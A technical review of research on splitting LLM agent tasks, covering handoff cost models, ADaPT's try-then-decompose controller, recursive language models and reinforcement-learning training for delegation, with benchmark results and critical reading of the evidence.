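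Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tried to calculate where the balance tips. In their model, each step of a task adds k tokens to a single agent's context, and a longer context makes errors more likely. Starting afresh avoids that cost, but the next agent has only a summary of s tokens to work from, which costs h in lost information. They measure reliability as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that the losses from successive steps add up. If the loss per step rises by λ for each token in the context, and a new agent takes over after every step, splitting wins when the number of steps L satisfies

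L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

They chose k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02 for illustration, which gives a threshold of 21.5, so splitting is better at 22 or more steps. If context length has no effect on accuracy (λ = 0), splitting is never better, which agrees with Tran and Kiela.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task in which gpt-oss-20b updated a running balance one transaction at a time. Some transactions referred back to amounts from up to 12 steps earlier. In the split system, a new agent took over every five transactions with a note from the previous one. As a single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its error rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%. From this curve and a separate measurement of the loss from handoffs, they calculated that splitting the task should work better from about 10 transactions.

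Splitting did better at all three lengths the two researchers tried. The final balance was right in 64% of cases with splitting and 49% without it after 20 transactions, 18% and 4% after 50, and 10% and 0% after 100. On a related score that leaves out percentage fees, the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the observed ones. The crossover remains untested because the shortest run had 20 transactions. The evidence also comes from one model and one task, and the researchers settled their method of analysis after the runs were complete. They gave both systems the same limit per step but let the split system write its notes on top of that, so it generated twice as many tokens at 20 transactions. Splitting was still more accurate at 100 transactions, where the token totals were almost equal.

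In the same paper, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, and the model's arithmetic hardly changed. At the longest length, however, it left out the required answer line in about a quarter of cases, though the right number was usually elsewhere in the response. As with Khot's arithmetic results, a strict answer-reading program could make these omissions look like failures of reasoning.

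Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, asked what splitting a task can achieve in principle when each agent holds a different part of the input. They proved that a single agent, modelled as an idealised transformer with a window large enough for the task, can imitate any such system with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. Splitting therefore can't save work overall, though it can save time. For example, w agents can find whether a string of N bits has an odd number of 1s in about N/w + log w successive steps, by each counting the 1s in their own part and then combining the results.

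Multi-hop questions don't benefit in this way. To find the boss of George's friend, a system must identify the friend before looking up the boss, and different agents may hold the two facts. In the worst case, a question with k hops takes at least on the order of k messages, and adding agents does not substantially reduce the number of successive steps. Multiple agents can, however, search more facts than one context window can hold.

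Rizvi-Martel and his co-authors also tried this with Llama models. They divided the facts among several agents, which looked up one hop at a time, and compared this with a vote among agents that each saw all the facts. Dividing the facts generally did better, and its advantage grew with the number of hops. Voting sometimes did better on four-hop questions, the shortest they tried. The MuSiQue questions on which Tran and Kiela's single agent did so well also have four hops.

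## ADaPT: splitting a task only after an attempt fails

Decomposed Prompting splits every task, including those a single call could solve. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) proposed ADaPT, which tries the whole task first and splits it only if that attempt fails. They worked with agents that act over many steps, for example to find objects in a simulated house. In such settings, it is often hard to predict which step will cause trouble.

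### The procedure

ADaPT has two prompted parts, an executor and a planner. The executor attempts a task one action at a time and finishes by writing "task completed" or "task failed". Its prompt demonstrates basic skills, such as picking up or heating an object. If the executor fails, the planner splits the task, usually into three to five steps. It joins the steps with AND if they must all succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough.

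As in Decomposed Prompting, a controller connects the two. For a task T at level k, starting from k = 1, and a maximum depth d, it works as follows:

1. If k > d, return "failed".
2. Run the executor on T. If it reports success, return "completed".
3. Otherwise, get steps T₁, …, Tₙ from the planner, run this whole procedure on them at level k + 1, and combine the results using the planner's ANDs and ORs.

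Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the desk in an unfamiliar house. The executor tries and fails. The planner then writes three steps: find and take the mug AND clean it at the sink AND put it on the desk. The executor fails at the first step because it doesn't know where the mug is. The planner splits that step into options: take the mug from the countertop OR from a cabinet OR from a drawer. The executor tries these places in turn until it has the mug. It can then clean the mug and put it on the desk without further planning.

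The list-reversal prompt in Decomposed Prompting also called itself, but it split every list of more than three items, whether or not the model needed it to. ADaPT tries each task directly first and splits it only if the attempt fails. If an attempt takes compute a and succeeds with probability p, and splitting would take compute s, then trying first takes a + (1 − p)s on average. This is less than always splitting takes if a < ps. An attempt that takes a third as much compute as splitting is therefore worth making if it succeeds more than a third of the time, provided that a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

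### Results with GPT-3.5

Prasad and her co-authors compared ADaPT with several other ways of running an agent. ReAct chooses one action at a time and has to keep track of any plan as it goes. Plan-and-execute writes one detailed plan at the start and never revises it. For the mug, that plan would list the countertop, cabinet and drawer in advance, and the task would fail if the mug were somewhere else. Reflexion repeats the entire task after a failure, using written notes on what went wrong. LATS searches through alternative sequences of actions.

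The agents worked in three text environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and WebShop is a shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The researchers created the third, TextCraft, where agents make Minecraft items whose ingredients often have to be made first. A beehive, for example, needs planks, which are made from logs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld (134 tasks) | WebShop (100) | TextCraft (200) |
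|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Repeated ReAct | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| LATS | – | 38 | – |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and each comes from a single run. The evidence is strongest on TextCraft, where ADaPT's 20-point lead over Reflexion is about four times the standard error. But TextCraft was built around nested sub-tasks, which suit the method.

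The evidence for ADaPT on WebShop is weak. The gain of up to 27 points reported in the paper's abstract is ADaPT's lead over plan-and-execute, the weakest method. Its lead over LATS is 6 points, and the LATS score comes from another paper. With 100 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. WebShop also gives partial credit for products that meet some of the buyer's requirements, and on that measure ADaPT scored 60.0, below Reflexion (64.2) and LATS (75.9). Prasad and colleagues prefer the success rate because a program that buys the first search result gets 58.3 in partial credit while completing only 24% of the tasks.

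ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion and repeated ReAct, so extra calls alone don't explain its lead over them. Plain ReAct and plan-and-execute often made fewer calls.

### Does the splitting adapt?

Prasad and colleagues claim that ADaPT adjusts to the task's difficulty and the model's ability. On TextCraft, successful runs used an average depth of 1.9 for two-level recipes and 2.8 for three-level ones. This is largely a result of the algorithm, which splits a task further only after a failure, because harder recipes fail more often. ADaPT completed 78.2% of the two-level tasks and 38.7% of the three-level ones. Those successes make up its entire TextCraft score, so it appears to have solved none of the 11 four-level tasks.

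ReAct's success rates by depth were 26.9% and 1.8%. Even if it had solved every four-level task, its overall score would be only about 17%, so these rates can't come from the same run as the 19% in the main results. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

The researchers also tested ADaPT with different executors. An executor whose prompt showed only basic skills completed 3.3% of the ALFWorld development tasks by itself and 41.7% with ADaPT. When the prompts included full examples of each type of household task, ReAct completed 56.7% of the test tasks, plan-and-execute 63.4% and ADaPT 79.8%. With the standard executor, plan-and-execute had only matched ReAct. A fixed plan is more useful when the executor can carry out each step, but revising the plan after failures still helped.

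The planner and executor can also be different models. Llama-2-70B completed 20.4% of the development tasks alone and 43.3% when GPT-3.5 did the planning. Since the controller calls the planner only after a failure, a cheap executor can handle most of the model calls.

### When the model misjudges its own success

ADaPT depends on the executor to report correctly whether it succeeded. If the executor wrongly reports failure, the system wastes some calls, but if it wrongly reports success, the controller stops and nothing corrects the mistake.

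Let p be the probability that a direct attempt succeeds, q the probability that the executor notices a failure, and s the probability that splitting then solves the task. If the executor always recognises its successes, the overall success rate is

p + (1 − p)qs.

With p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the success rate is 65% if the executor detects every failure and 44% if it detects 40% of them, even though the planner is just as good.

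On ALFWorld and TextCraft, where it is usually clear whether an agent has an item, the model overestimated its success only slightly. On WebShop, where a product can meet some requirements and miss others, the model overestimated its success rate by more than 30 points. The real rate was 44%, so the model must have counted more than half of its failures as successes. ADaPT therefore often stopped when it should have split the task further.

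As a remedy, Prasad and colleagues suggest outside checks, such as a separate model trained to verify results, and better self-evaluation, but they tested neither. For TextCraft, an ordinary program could check the agent's inventory. Checking whether a sofa matches a shopper's description is harder, and a second model could make the same mistake as the first.

### The same tasks with newer models

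Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, returned to TextCraft and ALFWorld with gpt-4o-mini. Plain ReAct now completed 94.3% of TextCraft's two-level recipes and 82.5% of the three-level ones. A system that split every task in advance, and could retry a step but not return to earlier ones, completed 88.0% and 61.0%. They didn't run ADaPT, but a system that first tries each task directly would seldom need to split the two-level ones.

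ALFWorld gave the opposite result. ReAct completed 33.8% of the tasks, the system with retries 44.3%, and a system that could return to any earlier sub-task 58.2%. An agent in an unfamiliar house may discover late that it searched the wrong place, so it helps to be able to go back. ADaPT is less able to do this because its controller doesn't reopen a step that the executor has reported as complete.

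By November 2026, the best published ALFWorld scores were well above ADaPT's. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. *MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% for Qwen3-8B without changing the model's weights, compared with 79.6% for ReAct with the same model. The MetaDecomp system stores procedures from past successes and, much like ADaPT, revises its plan when progress stalls. A smaller model scored 82.1% when its initial plans were generated in the style of ADaPT and 85.1% when they were based on the task description alone. The difference is four games in single runs, which is too small to favour either method.

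Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the prompts and step limits. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), plain ReAct scored 20.1% with Gemma-4-26B and 14.9% with Qwen3.5-9B, though both models are newer than the one that ReAct used to score 79.6%.

### Recursive Language Models

In ADaPT, a fixed program decides when to split. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model make this decision when handling long inputs. They store the input as a variable in a Python session, and the model initially sees only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reading the rest. The model then writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. The calls can run in a loop, so a few lines of code can process thousands of passages.

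At a recursion depth of 1, these calls go to an ordinary language model. At greater depths, the called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls. Greater depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long text. Its F1 was 0.1 when it read the text directly, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. On the other three benchmarks, going from depth 1 to depth 3 changed its score by no more than 4 points. Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse on average with more depth, and its score on OOLONG, which requires labeling and counting entries, fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the code it wrote, which spread through the additional calls.

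Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found similar problems with two other models. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2, and Kimi K2 fell from 60.0% to 55.0%. Kimi K2 scored highest without recursion, at 86.6%. On a simple search task, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang used only 20 questions per test and ran each test once, so the drops from depth 1 to depth 2 amount to one or two questions. DeepSeek's score of 0% without recursion is also misleading, because it found answers but wrote them in the wrong format.

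### Why depth could matter

There is a theoretical reason to want deeper recursion. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a model that can pause, solve a sub-task in a fresh context and bring back only the answer. They proved that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in T steps on an input of n tokens, such a model can solve it with no single context longer than about

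n + O(log T) tokens.

The proof breaks a long computation into small questions about its state at a given time and place. Each context needs to hold only the input and enough tokens to identify one question.

A chain of thought in a single context needs far more room than recursion does. By a bound from Merrill and Sabharwal's work, a model with a context of S tokens can compute no more than a Turing machine can in roughly S² steps. A problem that really needs a trillion steps would therefore take on the order of a million tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Recursion reduces the necessary context exponentially because that context can grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40.

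The theorem assumes that the whole input fits in each context, so it doesn't cover the very long documents for which Zhang and his co-authors designed their system. It also sets no limit on the depth of recursion or the total number of tokens. The depth can grow exponentially, and the model may have to solve the same sub-task many times. If the depth has a fixed limit, recursion can do no more than a single context that the model periodically summarises. Like the results on chain of thought, the theorem concerns an idealised transformer and shows only that suitable weights exist.

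Yang and colleagues also trained small models to reproduce the search for a winning move in Go on a 4×4 board. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of the searches exactly, compared with 73.4% for a chain of thought. On longer searches, the recursive model scored 38.5% and the chain of thought 1.0%. A follow-up by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, suggests why. A model that can see all the earlier steps may learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate value that always equals the final answer in the training data. A separate context hides that value, so the model has to solve the sub-task. On problems like those in training, a chain of thought matches the recursive model with enough training data.

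### Training a model to delegate

Prompting a model to use recursion doesn't teach it when recursion is worthwhile. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained this by reinforcement learning, the approach that had taught other models to call tools. Their agent can launch copies of itself on sub-tasks, and the copies can launch more. Training updates the same model from the attempts at every level. An agent with task X that delegates a set C of sub-tasks receives the reward

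R(X) = s(X) + λ · (1/|C|) · Σ s(c), summed over the sub-tasks c in C,

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, or a score in between. The second term is zero if the agent delegates nothing.

With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and delegates four sub-tasks, three of them successfully, gets 1 + 0.4 × ¾ = 1.3. If its own task fails, it gets only the bonus of 0.3. An agent that solves the task alone gets 1, so the bonus favours delegation even when it isn't needed. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus on one benchmark to encourage delegation early in training and set λ to zero on the other two. The bonus depends on the share of sub-tasks that succeed because rewarding their number led the agent to launch many easy, unnecessary sub-tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

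TextCraft-Synth, their main test, replaces Minecraft's recipes with invented ones that can have many more levels. They trained Qwen3-4B on recipes of four to six levels, once as a single agent and once as a recursive one, and tested both agents on easier and harder recipes. The table shows the percentage completed with two context window sizes.

| Recipe levels | Single, 256K tokens | Recursive, 256K | Single, 8K | Recursive, 8K |
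|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 4–6 | 87 | 98 | 17 | 96 |
| 7–9 | 20 | 88 | 0 | 88 |

The larger window could hold every task, so neither a lack of space nor a lack of attempts explains the single agent's 20% success rate on the hardest recipes. When the researchers gave it 25 tries at each hard task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded, it reached 48% and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took an average of 73 seconds and the single agent took 180, because the recursive agent could run many sub-tasks at the same time.

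This is good evidence that deep recursion can work after training, but the task is favourable. Each sub-task is a smaller version of the original, and the environment can check exactly whether an item has been made, so training doesn't rely on the agent judging its own success, which is a problem in ADaPT. The recursive agent's prompt also recommends delegation and explains how to estimate the steps a sub-task needs. For the other two benchmarks, GPT-5-mini had to judge the sub-tasks.

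One of those was DeepDive, a set of difficult research questions. Recursion raised the success rate from 24% to 40% on 50 test questions, but the recursive agent took about 18 times as long on the questions that both agents answered, because most searches had to wait for earlier results. Gandhi and colleagues also trained agents to answer questions that required finding a single email. The recursive agent improved faster at first, but the single agent caught up.
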